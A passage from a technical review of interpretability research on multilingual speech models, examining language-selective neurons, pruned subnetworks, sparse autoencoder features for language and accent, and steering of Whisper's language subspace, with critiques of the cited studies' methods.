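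The test speech came from a speech generator, which used the same voice to read 1,000 Fleurs sentences in each language. This rules out the speaker and microphone cues that confound language probes, but the generator may make characteristic mistakes in each language. Nakai and colleagues listened to samples and found occasional errors in the Mandarin, such as inserted syllables. A neuron that responds to such errors would look like a Mandarin neuron, and only tests with natural speech could tell the two apart.

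In the speech encoder, the top 1,000 neurons for German are concentrated in layers 4 to 10, out of 24 layers numbered from 0. Certain pointwise convolutions, which recombine the coordinates of one frame at a time, contain more of these neurons than expected for their size, and the attention submodules contain fewer. In the text encoder, the German neurons are most concentrated in the first layer, where spelling and common words are already enough to identify the language. Nakai and colleagues report these layer patterns only for German, so the range may differ for Japanese.

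Probes on POWSM and PhoneticXeus, by contrast, scored highest near the end of the encoder. These are different models, but a single model could show both results if its later layers spread the same information over more coordinates. The number of neurons that respond to one language would then fall while the probe score stayed high.

A neuron can also be selective for a language without having an individual function in processing it. SeamlessM4T's speech encoder is a w2v-BERT 2.0 model, and Krahn and Fosler-Lussier found that languages in w2v-BERT 2.0 differed mainly by a constant offset. The German offset shifts a neuron's average by the same amount in every German clip, and AP is computed from these averages. Some of the 1,000 neurons may therefore be selective only because the German offset is large for them.

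### Do speech and text use the same neurons?

SeamlessM4T's speech and text encoders feed the same decoder, so Nakai and colleagues could compare the decoder neurons that best separate spoken languages with those that best separate written ones. They ranked the neurons at several output steps, averaging each neuron's activity over the tokens up to that step. They did the same in the language model that generates Qwen2-Audio's text.

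To measure sharing, they count how many of a language's 1,000 speech neurons are also among the text neurons of any of the five languages. They average this over the languages and over both directions, speech to text and text to speech. As baselines, they use random neurons from the same layers and submodules, and "mid-ranked" neurons, whose AP is near the median.

| Model and output step | Top 1,000 neurons | Random neurons | Mid-ranked neurons |
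|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T, step 1 | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| SeamlessM4T, step 6 | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| SeamlessM4T, step 11 | 7% | 15% | 1% |
| Qwen2-Audio, step 1 | 45% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, step 6 | 46% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, step 11 | 47% | 14% | 0% |

Qwen2-Audio shares about three times as many neurons as the random baseline. In SeamlessM4T, the top neurons overlap less than random ones do, so the 5 to 7% is not evidence of a small shared core. At face value, it suggests that the neurons most selective for speech tend to differ from those most selective for text, but the comparison is not quite fair. Five random sets barely overlap one another and together cover nearly 5,000 neurons. If the real sets for, say, French and Spanish text have many neurons in common, the five together cover fewer, so fewer speech neurons would match them by chance.

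The few neurons that SeamlessM4T does share are not spread randomly across languages. Nakai and colleagues report the proportion of the overlap that falls within one language, corrected for chance. Undoing the correction gives 57% at the first step, compared with 20% by chance. By step 6 this proportion drops to 34%, while the proportion between related languages grows from 20% to 45%. The scores imply one group of three languages and one of two, presumably the European and the East Asian ones. In Qwen2-Audio, essentially all of the overlap is within one language at every step.

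An exact permutation test checks whether chance could explain this preference. It pairs the five speech sets with the five text sets in all 120 possible ways and counts how many pairings overlap at least as much as the correct one. For Qwen2-Audio, the correct pairing had the most overlap at each step, which gives p = 1/120 = 0.0083. For SeamlessM4T, p was also 0.0083 at the first step, but it was 0.0417 (5/120) at steps 6 and 11, which was not significant after correcting for testing several steps. Random neurons in SeamlessM4T gave p = 0.11.

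The first-step result has a weakness that the permutation test does not remove. At that step, SeamlessM4T's mid-ranked neurons, which were supposed to barely respond to language, overlap as much between speech and text as the top 1,000 do, and 85% of their overlap is within one language, compared with 57% for the top neurons. Selectivity for language therefore cannot fully explain the same-language pattern at the first step. At steps 6 and 11, the pattern almost disappears among the mid-ranked neurons.

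The contrast between the two models is better supported. It holds for set sizes other than 1,000, and when Nakai and colleagues correlated the AP scores of all neurons instead of comparing the top sets, Qwen2-Audio again matched speech and text of the same language most closely. They speculate that training causes the difference. Qwen2-Audio's speech encoder comes from Whisper, which was trained on paired speech and text, while SeamlessM4T's was first trained on speech alone. The wording of Qwen2-Audio's instruction would also be worth checking, because if it names the source language, a neuron that responds to the word "German" would rank high for both speech and text, and the overlap would be perfect for a reason unrelated to the sound of German.

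### How specific is "language-specific"?

Some neurons will always make up the top 1,000 or the lowest 1%, so either rule would return a set of "German neurons" even from a network that had never processed German. The size of that set doesn't measure how selective its neurons are. The AP of the thousandth neuron would be more informative than its rank, especially when compared with the AP of the thousandth neuron after researchers shuffle the language labels.

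Counts from LAPE can mislead in a similar way. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) applied the method to M2D, a general audio model trained to predict hidden parts of unlabelled sounds. Using recordings in six languages, the method labelled an average of 199 neurons as specific to each language, or nearly 1,200 in total. But the model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so the lowest 1%, which LAPE selects, is only about 370 neurons. On average, each selected neuron must therefore have been counted for at least three of the six languages.

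A network of the same design trained on labelled sounds had 107 such neurons per language. Kawamura and colleagues take M2D's larger number as a sign that learning without labels produces more class-specific neurons. But both selections start from the same 1%, so the larger number could equally mean that each of M2D's neurons is active for more languages and is therefore less specific.

In M2D, German shares many neurons with English, while Spanish, French, Italian and Russian form another cluster. Kawamura and colleagues connect this with vowels, because German and English weaken unstressed vowels more than the Romance languages do. Russian fits this explanation badly, because it also weakens unstressed vowels but clusters with the Romance languages. Still, a neuron that responds to a property of vowels would look language-specific in any test set where only one or two languages have that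 property. It would also respond to a foreign accent with the same vowels.

A neuron can help represent more than one feature. In Chowdhury and colleagues' speaker network, about 40% of the neurons selected for voice identity were also selected for the speaker's gender. A network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons (superposition), and then hardly any neuron would represent only one feature.

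### Subnetworks from pruning

Other studies look for language-specific weights instead of neurons. Pruning sets a large part of a network's weights to zero, and the remaining weights form a subnetwork. If the network needs different weights for each language, pruning it with speech in one language should leave a different subnetwork than pruning it with speech in another.

In *Learning ASR pathways*, Yang, Tjandra and colleagues (2022) pruned a recognizer for English, French, Italian and Dutch, with about 100 million weights, to get a subnetwork for each language. For each language, they trained the recognizer on that language alone and repeatedly removed the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero, until about 71% were gone. In the better of two variants, they reset the surviving weights to their original values after each round. They then trained all four subnetworks together for 200,000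 steps, with each batch of speech changing only the weights in its own language's subnetwork.

| Recognizer | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Unpruned | 15.6% |
| One subnetwork for all languages | 18.8% |
| A random subnetwork per language | 16.8% |
| A learned subnetwork per language | 14.8% |

The single subnetwork hurt Italian most, raising its error rate from 18.9% to 25.7%, and did little damage to English, which had by far the most training speech. Separate subnetworks avoided this damage, and the learned ones outperformed the random ones by two points, so pruning found weights that suit each language.

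But even random subnetworks did better than the shared one. Almost any set of weights can evidently work well for a language if training reserves that set for it. The final subnetworks partly result from the 200,000 training steps that followed, and they do not show that the original recognizer had separate weights for Dutch. *Dynamic ASR Pathways* (2023) also lets the subnetworks themselves change during training.

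The learned subnetworks also overlap heavily. Each keeps about 29% of the weights that pruning could remove. Four subnetworks of that size, chosen independently, would together cover about 75% of those weights, but the subnetworks for the four languages covered only 45%. The variant with less overlap had a higher error rate, 15.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the better variant's advantage to its return to the original weights, which helps preserve what all four languages use.

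### What happens when the neurons are gone

Ablation can test whether a model needs its language-selective neurons, but there is little ablation evidence for speech. Kawamura and colleagues set class-specific neurons in M2D to zero, but for music and emotion, not for language. Removing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech made a classifier that used M2D's output worse at recognizing both emotions, while removing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. Oddly, removing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved the recognition of country and pop.

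The closest comparison for language comes from text models. Tang and colleagues switched off each language's neurons in LLaMA-2 and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
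| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Each language's scores fall most when its own neurons are removed, so the selection does identify neurons that matter particularly to that language. But French answers are almost as bad without the Spanish neurons as without the French ones, and every ablation lowers every score to some degree. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters that the two scripts share. Even in the model family with the best causal evidence, "language-selective" is therefore a more accurate name for these neurons than "language-specific".

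No published study appears to have ablated language neurons in Whisper's encoder. Nakai and colleagues intervened on neurons that affect the output language, but in other models. Yanuka and colleagues edited Whisper's encoder, but they changed a language subspace, which is a set of directions across many neurons.

The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. A researcher could rank the encoder's neurons by AP on one set of speakers and corpora, then replace the activations of the top German neurons with their averages over all languages and test the model on another set. Replacing random neurons from the same layers would provide a control. Running the decoder with and without the German token would distinguish a change in the chosen language from damage to the transcript. If the neurons are specific to German, the edit should not change the output for Dutch speech.

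A large effect on German alone would be strong evidence, but no effect would be harder to interpret. The layer outputs of a Whisper Large encoder have 40,960 coordinates (32 layers × 1,280), so 1,000 neurons are 2.4% of them. If information about language is as redundant there as in the dialect network, the remaining neurons could supply the same information.

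## Sparse dictionary features for language and accent

When single neurons respond to too many things, researchers can instead test the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, with its strength on a given input, is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one property, such as a vowel, a laugh or a language. They have trained SAEs on Whisper's encoder, but none appears to have published a search for features that track the spoken language, and the closest evidence concerns accent.

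### Why neurons mix sounds

In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov looked at which sounds activate single neurons about halfway through the encoder of Whisper Tiny. One neuron was most active on "j" and less active on "sh", "ch" and "tr", and its negative values were mostly on "s". Those sounds are similar, so a single property could explain much of the pattern. Another neuron is harder to explain that way, because both its highest and lowest values were on "m".

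Superposition would produce such neurons. If only a few properties of sound occur in any one frame, their directions can overlap without much interference. With two neurons and three properties, the directions could be 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for a rolled "r", (−0.5, 0.87) for a nasal vowel and (−0.5, −0.87) for background hiss. The first neuron is positive for the "r" and negative for both the vowel and the hiss.

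An SAE tries to recover the three directions from the two neurons. It has an encoding step and a decoding step:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoding step computes a score for every dictionary entry, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. The decoding step multiplies each remaining score by its entry's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both steps to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

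In this example, the rows of W_enc are the same three directions, the constants are zero and k is 1:

| Frame | h | Scores for "r", vowel, hiss | After top-1 | ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "r" at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Vowel at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) |
| Hiss at strength 2 | (−1, −1.73) | −1, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | (−1, −1.73) |
| "r" at 2 with vowel at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) |

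The SAE separates the properties perfectly when they occur one at a time. In the last frame, it misses the vowel because the "r" reduces the vowel's score to zero. The vowel appears only in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ = (0, 0.87).

A feature can therefore be off while its property is present. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe another way this can happen, in which a specialized feature absorbs part of a broader one. For example, a feature for Austrian speech could replace a general German feature on Austrian clips. The German feature would then look less reliable than the model's own representation of German.

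Sadov's own SAE for Whisper Tiny had only 200 features, so many still combined similar sounds. One feature responded mainly to "th". Reversing its sign on an example recording removed "th" from several places in the transcript. This test used one clip and had no control, but it suggests that the decoder uses the information in the feature.

### AudioSAE and the missing language test

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper Small and of HuBERT, an encoder that learned from unlabelled English speech. Both encoders have 12 layers with 768 coordinates each. Each SAE's dictionary has 6,144 features, eight times the number of coordinates. The SAEs use batch top-k with k = 50, which keeps the 50 × n highest scores over n frames, so a complicated frame can have more than 50 active features and a simple one fewer. Training each SAE used just under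 2,800 hours of audio, about 40% of it speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.

Two SAEs that start from different random weights may learn different dictionaries, so a feature that appears in only one may be an accident of training. To check for this, Aparin and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs. They count two features as the same if both are active on more than half of the frames where at least one is active. They report that over 50% of features recur.

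That figure needs qualifying because the comparison between random starts covers only HuBERT. On speech, the share was 7% in layer 1, 29% in layer 4, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. In the last layer, it was 37% on music and 30% on other sounds. For Whisper, the paper compares the finished SAE with an earlier stage of its own training. This does not show what a fresh start would have produced, so a language feature found in one Whisper SAE would need to be checked in another.

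AudioSAE did not test its features for spoken language. Its classification tests cover the speaker's gender, background noise, accent and emotion, and other tests cover vowels, phonemes and sounds such as laughter. The corpus table lists the type, length and sampling weight of each dataset but not its languages. The two largest speech collections, LibriSpeech and LibriHeavy, are English audiobooks. AudioSAE therefore does not show whether Whisper has language features, and its dictionaries are not well suited to finding out. On training audio that is nearly all English, a feature for English would be active whenever someone spoke, just like a feature for speech in general.

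These dictionaries may leave out information that Whisper needs to recognize Chinese. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reduced the text Whisper invents for recordings without speech by changing 10 to 25 SAE features, so encoder features can affect the output. But replacing the activation h with its SAE reconstruction ĥ harmed Chinese recognition even with no feature changed. The figures below are for Fleurs, with errors per 100 words for English and per 100 characters for Chinese. The SAE results are averages over the layers where the researchers inserted the SAE.

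| Model | English, no SAE | English, with SAE | Chinese, no SAE | Chinese, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Small | 9.6 | 8.8 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 19.1 |

The paper attributes this to the SAE's training data, which probably contained no Chinese speech. The results for Whisper Small fit this explanation well. In large-v3 the average error roughly doubles in both languages, so at some layers the reconstruction must be poor for English too. Late in that encoder, though, the languages differ clearly. At layer 26, with ten features also changed, the error was 6.1 for English and 21.5 for Chinese. Some of the information Whisper needs for Mandarin is evidently in the part of h that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so a search through the features alone would miss it.

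### How many features carry an accent

Aparin and colleagues' accent test uses VCTK, a collection of English sentences read by many speakers. They took 1,500 clips for each of five accents: American, British, Indian, Irish and Scottish. For each clip, they reduced every feature to its highest value over the frames. They then ranked the features by Fisher score, which compares how far the accents' averages are apart with how much a feature varies within each accent:

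F = Σ_a n_a (μ_a − μ)² / Σ_a n_a σ_a²

Here n_a is the number of clips with accent a, μ_a and σ_a² are the feature's mean and variance on those clips, and μ is its mean on all clips.

In one experiment, the researchers kept only the highest-ranked features, rebuilt the activation vectors from them and trained a classifier to recognize the accent. In the other, they masked the highest-ranked features, rebuilt the vectors from the rest and trained another classifier. Each classifier was newly trained on the rebuilt vectors, so it could use any accent information that remained in them.

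Accuracy rose steeply as they added features, then levelled off at about 500 to 3,000 features for accent and emotion, the two tasks with five classes. For gender and noise, 10 to 150 features were enough. To erase accent, they had to remove about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary. Random features had weaker effects in both experiments, so the top-ranked features are related to accent. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give the numbers, so it is hard to tell how accurate the classifier was with, say, the first 50 features.

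These counts could be too high or too low. Fisher scores rate each feature separately, so two features that respond to the same Scottish vowel both rank near the top, although the second adds little. A selection that skipped such duplicates might need fewer than 500 features. But every VCTK speaker has one accent, and the paper does not mention using different speakers for training and testing. A classifier could therefore seem to recognize accents by recognizing voices, and some of the 2,000 features may distinguish voices rather than accents.

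The paper's abstract gives a different figure for erasing a concept, 19 to 27% of features, which comes from a test on vowels. Five speakers read out the letters of the alphabet, and the researchers removed features in order of how well they distinguished "A". After they removed 1,152 features (19%), a classifier could hardly recognize "A", but it still recognized the other vowels well until more than 27% of the features (about 1,660) were gone. This suggests that the features separate the vowels to some extent.

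Information about a vowel is spread across many features, even though a vowel is a far simpler property than an accent or a language. The same paper reports that the best one or two features are enough to tell a vowel from the others. So a feature can detect "A" almost perfectly while more than a thousand others also contain information about it. Similarly, if Whisper has a feature that is active only on German, ablating it could leave the choice of language unchanged, because other features may also contain information about the language.

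The number of features that must be removed to erase a vowel depends heavily on the classifier used to test for it. When the researchers added standard regularization, which discourages large weights, removing 160 to 400 features seemed to erase a vowel in HuBERT's last layer. They prefer the higher figure from the unregularized classifier because it can detect weak traces that the regularized one misses. But the unregularized classifier converged badly, since there were more features than training clips. The true redundancy is therefore uncertain, though even the lower figure is far more than one feature per vowel.

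### Accent in audio codecs

Two other studies from 2026 used SAEs to study accent in neural audio codecs. A codec compresses speech into a short sequence of codes and rebuilds the waveform from them. It has to preserve the speaker's accent so that the rebuilt speech sounds like the original, whereas a recognizer should write the same words whatever the accent and can discard accent information that does not help it do so. Results from codecs therefore show how an SAE can divide up accent information, but not how much of it a recognizer keeps.

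Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged the vectors from each of four codecs over each recording and trained SAEs on the averages, with 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. They then tested whether a classifier could tell American from British accents, or American from accents outside both regions, for speakers who were not in the training data.

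They also separated two ways in which features could encode an accent. One classifier received only the positions of the active features, meaning which ones were on. Another received only their magnitudes, sorted from largest to smallest, with no information about which feature each one belonged to. The table shows the American–British test at the strictest sparsity and with the smallest dictionary. The score is macro-F1, which averages a combination of precision and recall over the two accents. (Wang and colleagues report losses relative to the full vector, which the table converts to scores.)

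| Codec | Full vector | All SAE information | Positions only | Magnitudes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 80.2 | 63.0 | 41.1 | 60.6 |
| DAC | 79.7 | 74.2 | 69.9 | 74.7 |
| Mimi | 88.8 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4 | 87.9 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Mimi and SpeechTokenizer were trained partly to imitate speech encoders such as HuBERT, so their vectors represent phonetic content more directly. For these two, knowing only which features are active works nearly as well as using the complete features, which is consistent with certain features standing for certain accented sounds. For DAC, which was trained mainly to reproduce sound, the magnitudes alone work as well as the complete features.

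EnCodec's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Its vectors have only 128 coordinates, and the sparsity rule gave it seven active features per recording, compared with 52 for DAC and SpeechTokenizer. With positions alone, it scored 41.1, exactly what a classifier would get by always answering "American", since 69.9% of the test clips are American. The seven positions evidently carried no information about accent. With less strict sparsity, the losses shrank toward zero for all four codecs.

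A classifier can show only that the features contain accent information. In a follow-up with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the features and measured the effect with an accent classifier. They trained SAEs on single frames from five codecs, then selected, for each accent, the 30 features that were active relatively more often in that accent than in the other. To move a recording from American to British, they set the British features to a positive value α and the American ones to −α, but only where these features were already active. They then rebuilt the waveform.

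In all five codecs, the predicted accent shifted as intended in both directions between American and British accents. Increasing α did not reliably strengthen the shift, and in DAC and EnCodec it sometimes reversed. Moving South Asian accents toward American worked more consistently than moving American accents toward South Asian. Part of this difference may come from the classifier, which gave the original American recordings only a 57% probability of being American when the alternative was South Asian.

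Steering also increased a recognizer's word errors on the rebuilt recordings and lowered their predicted sound quality, so the 60 features contained more than accent. As a control, the researchers steered randomly chosen features in Mimi, which produced smaller shifts. But the edit affects only active features, and the selection procedure had excluded rarely active ones from the 60. If the random set included many of these, steering it changed the vectors less often, which would partly explain the smaller shifts. A fairer control would use random features that are active as often as the 60.

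### Accents that sound like another language

If a recognizer's language features respond to individual sounds, they should also respond to those sounds in accented speech, so a German speaker's English could activate a German feature. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, found that language identifiers make this kind of error, often mistaking accented speech for the speaker's native language or a related one. Shuffling short spans of the recording hardly changed the identifiers' answers, so they must rely mostly on sounds and short sound sequences, which an accent alters, and make little use of the longer stretches that would reveal the words.

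*Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) measured how often MMS-LID-4017, a language identifier built on Meta's MMS encoder, mistakes accented English for another language. The model correctly labelled 93% of clips as English in one corpus of non-native English, 57% in another and only 14% in Svarah, a corpus of Indian English. Most of the wrong labels were the speaker's first language or a language related to or in contact with it. For example, the model labelled Hindi-accented English as Punjabi or Telugu, and Spanish-accented English as Catalan.

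The same paper estimates accent strength with a per-token penalty that rises as Whisper assigns the correct transcript a lower probability. The penalty averaged 1.80 on Svarah, 1.51 and 1.03 on the other two corpora, and 0.90 for native English. Ranking the corpora by error rate gives the same order, but noise or unusual words would also raise the penalty, and three corpora are too few to separate their effects from that of accent.

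Whisper's errors are less frequent and follow a different pattern. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports how often Whisper Small identified English correctly, with 1,000 clips per accent:

| Accent | Identified as English |
|---|---|
| Malaysian | 61.4% |
| Filipino | 74.5% |
| Singaporean | 75.2% |
| Welsh | 91.8% |
| Indian and South Asian | 96.7% |
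| United States | 98.5% |
| Hong Kong | 98.8% |

Whisper's result for Indian speakers is far better than MMS-LID's on Svarah. Whisper chooses among 99 languages, and English dominated its training, so it is more likely to label a doubtful clip as English. The recordings also differ, so the two models can't be compared directly. The accuracy table doesn't list the languages Whisper chose instead of English, so we can't tell from it whether Whisper labelled Malaysian speakers' English as Malay, as one might expect.

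Accent is a serious confound in any search for language features. A feature that is active on all the German clips in a test set and none of the English ones could represent either the German language or a German accent, because nearly all the German clips come from native speakers.

### How researchers find language features in text models

Language features are easier to find in text models because researchers can hold the meaning constant. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compared feature activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations into each target language. Since a sentence and its translation have the same meaning, a large average difference should come from the language. The study kept the three features with the largest difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*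 instead applied the entropy measure LAPE to SAE features and found language-specific ones mostly in the middle and late layers. These features identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard classifier.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, select features using only 100 sentences in the target language. For each sentence, they generate a string of random tokens of similar length. They keep the features that are active on every sentence but not on every random string. The second condition removes features for punctuation, spaces and other things that occur in any text. In Llama 3.1 8B, it eliminated nearly all candidates, usually leaving fewer than five features per language.

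Wong and colleagues then tested the remaining features by removing the two strongest in each layer and measuring how well the model predicted text. Prediction became much worse in the target language and stayed about the same in the others, with the largest effects in late layers. The exception was English, where removing the features changed almost nothing. They suggest that information about English is mixed with general concepts and spread over many features.

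This is much better evidence than a high selectivity score, but the main analysis covers only English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, and no two of these are as close as German and Dutch or Portuguese and Spanish. The selection procedure uses only one language at a time, so a feature shared by Portuguese and Spanish would pass, and an analysis of these five languages would not reveal the mistake.

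Wong and colleagues found a handful of features for a language, while AudioSAE found over a thousand for a vowel, but their tests measure different things. Wong and colleagues tested whether the model itself gets worse, while AudioSAE tested whether a newly trained classifier can still find the information anywhere. A model may depend on two features even if a classifier could recover the same answer from hundreds of others. Only an intervention on the recognizer can show whether something similar holds for speech.

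The SAE's training data also matters. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in whether they were trained on English or multilingual Wikipedia text. In Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual version was better at producing the intended language and preserving text quality. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were smaller and mostly in quality. The paper attributes the gains to a weakness of English dictionaries, which use their entries for distinctions common in English and represent other languages weakly. If that applies to speech, the SAEs trained for AudioSAE start at a disadvantage.

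An SAE is not always the best tool for changing the language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B in which steering along a simple difference between average activation vectors scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap, but the result is still a good reason to include the simple direction in any test.

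### A test for a language feature in Whisper

To look for language features in Whisper, a researcher should first train an SAE on speech in many languages. If a search of AudioSAE's dictionary failed, it would be unclear whether Whisper lacked such features or the SAE had missed them. Replacing h with the new SAE's reconstruction ĥ should also leave the language token and the transcript nearly unchanged in every language tested.

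Each language needs at least three corpora, such as audiobooks, crowd-sourced sentences and broadcasts, so that the researcher can select features using two and test them on the third, with new speakers. LangFIR's random strings have no obvious counterpart in speech. Shuffled German would not work, because Bafna and Wiesner's results suggest that a model still classifies it as German. Short fragments from many languages, spliced together at random, might work instead. Features that are always active on this audio probably represent speech in general.

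Accented speakers can then separate language from accent. Ideally, the same people would be recorded in both of their languages, which also controls for voice. An ideal feature of each kind would behave as follows:

| Recording | Feature for German | Feature for a German accent |
|---|---|---|
| German speaker, speaking German | on | on |
| French speaker, speaking German | on | off |
| German speaker, speaking French | off | on |
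| French speaker, speaking French | off | off |

Real features will fall between these two, and the two middle rows show where. Most existing corpora contain only the kinds of speech in the first and last rows, where the two features are identical.

The intervention should change the chosen feature without also discarding what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the formula

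h′ = h + W_dec (z′ − z)

where z′ is the list of features after the edit. In the two-neuron example, consider the frame with both an "r" and a vowel, h = (1.5, 0.87). Removing the "r" feature with this formula gives (0, 0.87), which still contains a trace of the vowel. Replacing h with the edited reconstruction would give (0, 0), so the vowel would disappear as well, and the researcher might blame the "r" feature for the damage. With a Whisper SAE that reconstructs Mandarin poorly, the same mistake could make almost any feature look essential for Mandarin.

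For German, the researcher would remove the best 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 features in turn and record the probability of the German token each time, because a single feature may have many substitutes. Supplying the German token by hand would show whether the edit had also damaged the transcription. The edits should not affect Dutch clips. Random control features should be active about as often as the German ones, and removing them should move the vectors about as far. Yanuka and colleagues similarly compare their edits to Whisper's language subspace with a random subspace of the same rank and a shift of the same size. The researcher should also try moving the vectors by the same amount along the difference between the German average and the average of the other languages. If this works much better than removing features, the SAE has captured only part of what the model uses.

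Misidentified accents would allow a more specific test. Whisper Small failed to recognize 386 of the 1,000 Malaysian English clips as English. Suppose that it picked Malay for many of these and that a "Malay" feature was active on them. A researcher could remove the feature, see whether Whisper then picks English, and repeat the edit on real Malay speech. If Whisper stops picking Malay in both cases, it uses the feature as evidence of Malay, and the Malaysian accent in English also activates it. If Whisper still recognizes real Malay, either the feature mainly tracks the accent or Malay speech contains enough other evidence. Removing larger groups of features could help to tell which.

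## Moving the encoder's language estimate and watching the output

The most direct evidence that a recognizer uses its language estimate comes from editing many neurons at once. Yanuka and colleagues found the few directions along which the average vectors of 16 languages differ. They then changed the vectors only along those directions while Whisper and two phone recognizers were running, and compared the outputs with and without the change.

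### Building the language subspace

The researchers build a separate subspace for each encoder block, or layer. They take the frames they used to train their language probe and average the vectors of each language, which gives 16 centroids. They then subtract the mean of the 16 centroids from each one. The centred vectors add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the other 15, and together they span at most 15 directions. In Whisper large-v3, the subspace covers 15 of 1,280 directions, or 1.2%.

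Some directions vary a lot within every language, for example with the vowel or the speaker's voice, and a frame's position along them is a poor guide to its language. Whitening corrects for this. The researchers compute a covariance matrix W, which describes how frames scatter around the centroid of their own language. They add a thousandth of the average variance to its diagonal, so that directions with almost no scatter don't dominate after rescaling. Multiplying by W^(−1/2) then gives the frames equal scatter in all directions. In this rescaled space, the researchers find 15 orthogonal directions V that span the centred centroids. The part of a vector h that lies in the language subspace is

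proj(h) = W^(1/2) V Vᵀ W^(−1/2) h

Read from right to left, the formula whitens the vector, keeps its part in the 15 directions and undoes the whitening.

To move a frame from language A toward language B, the edit removes the frame's own part in the subspace and inserts that of B's centroid, c_B:

new h = h − proj(h) + proj(c_B)

Suppose vectors have three coordinates, the first two form the language subspace, and there is no whitening. The frame is (2, 1, 5) and B's centroid is (−1, 3, 4). Removing the frame's part in the subspace leaves (0, 0, 5), and adding the centroid's part gives (−1, 3, 5). The third coordinate stays at 5, even though B's average there is 4, because the edit changes only the part in the subspace.

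Whitening changes how far the edit moves a frame. In this invented example, German frames average (1, 1) and French frames average (−1, −1). Within each language, the two coordinates vary independently. The first has a standard deviation of 1, and the second, which depends strongly on the vowel, has a standard deviation of 3. A German frame with an unusual vowel is at (1, 5). With or without whitening, the edit lowers the frame's two coordinates equally, because the language averages differ by 2 in each coordinate.

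Without whitening, the frame's position along the diagonal is the average of its coordinates, (1 + 5)/2 = 3. To reach −1, the edit subtracts 4 from each coordinate, which gives (−3, 1). With whitening, the coordinates are weighted 9 to 1, in inverse proportion to their variances, so the position is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The edit then subtracts 2.4 from each coordinate, which gives (−1.4, 2.6). A French frame with the same vowel would be at about (−1, 3), much closer to the whitened result. The unwhitened edit is further off because it removes part of the vowel along with the German.

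The researchers applied the edit at every frame, in every block from a chosen start block onward. They chose the start block and the whitening using one group of speakers and measured the results on another, so the reported effects are not just the best of many attempts on the same recordings.

### Whisper's choice of language

In Whisper large-v3, the edit covers blocks 21 to 31, the last 11 of the 32 (numbered from 0). It changes only the frames that contain audio, not the silence Whisper adds to fill a 30-second segment. Two of the 16 languages, Kinyarwanda and Zulu, have no language token in Whisper, which leaves 2,345 test clips in 14 languages. Each clip is in one language, A, and the researchers assigned it a target language, B, and a third language, C.

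Whisper itself chose the language token. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the tokens for A and B, and a separate text classifier estimated the probability that the transcript was in B. The table gives the average change from the unedited model, where A's token had an average probability of 0.963.

| Edit | Probability of A's token | Probability of B's token | Classifier's confidence that the text is in B |
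|---|---|---|---|
| Toward B | −0.447 | +0.201 | +0.221 |
| Toward C | −0.449 | +0.007 | +0.002 |
| To the mean of all 16 centroids | −0.276 | +0.008 | +0.003 |
| Random subspace, same rank and shift | −0.013 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

After the edit toward B, Whisper picked B for 28% of the clips and wrote those transcripts in B. Some are translations of what the speaker said. Others spell out the sounds of A in B's script, like English speech written in Greek letters.

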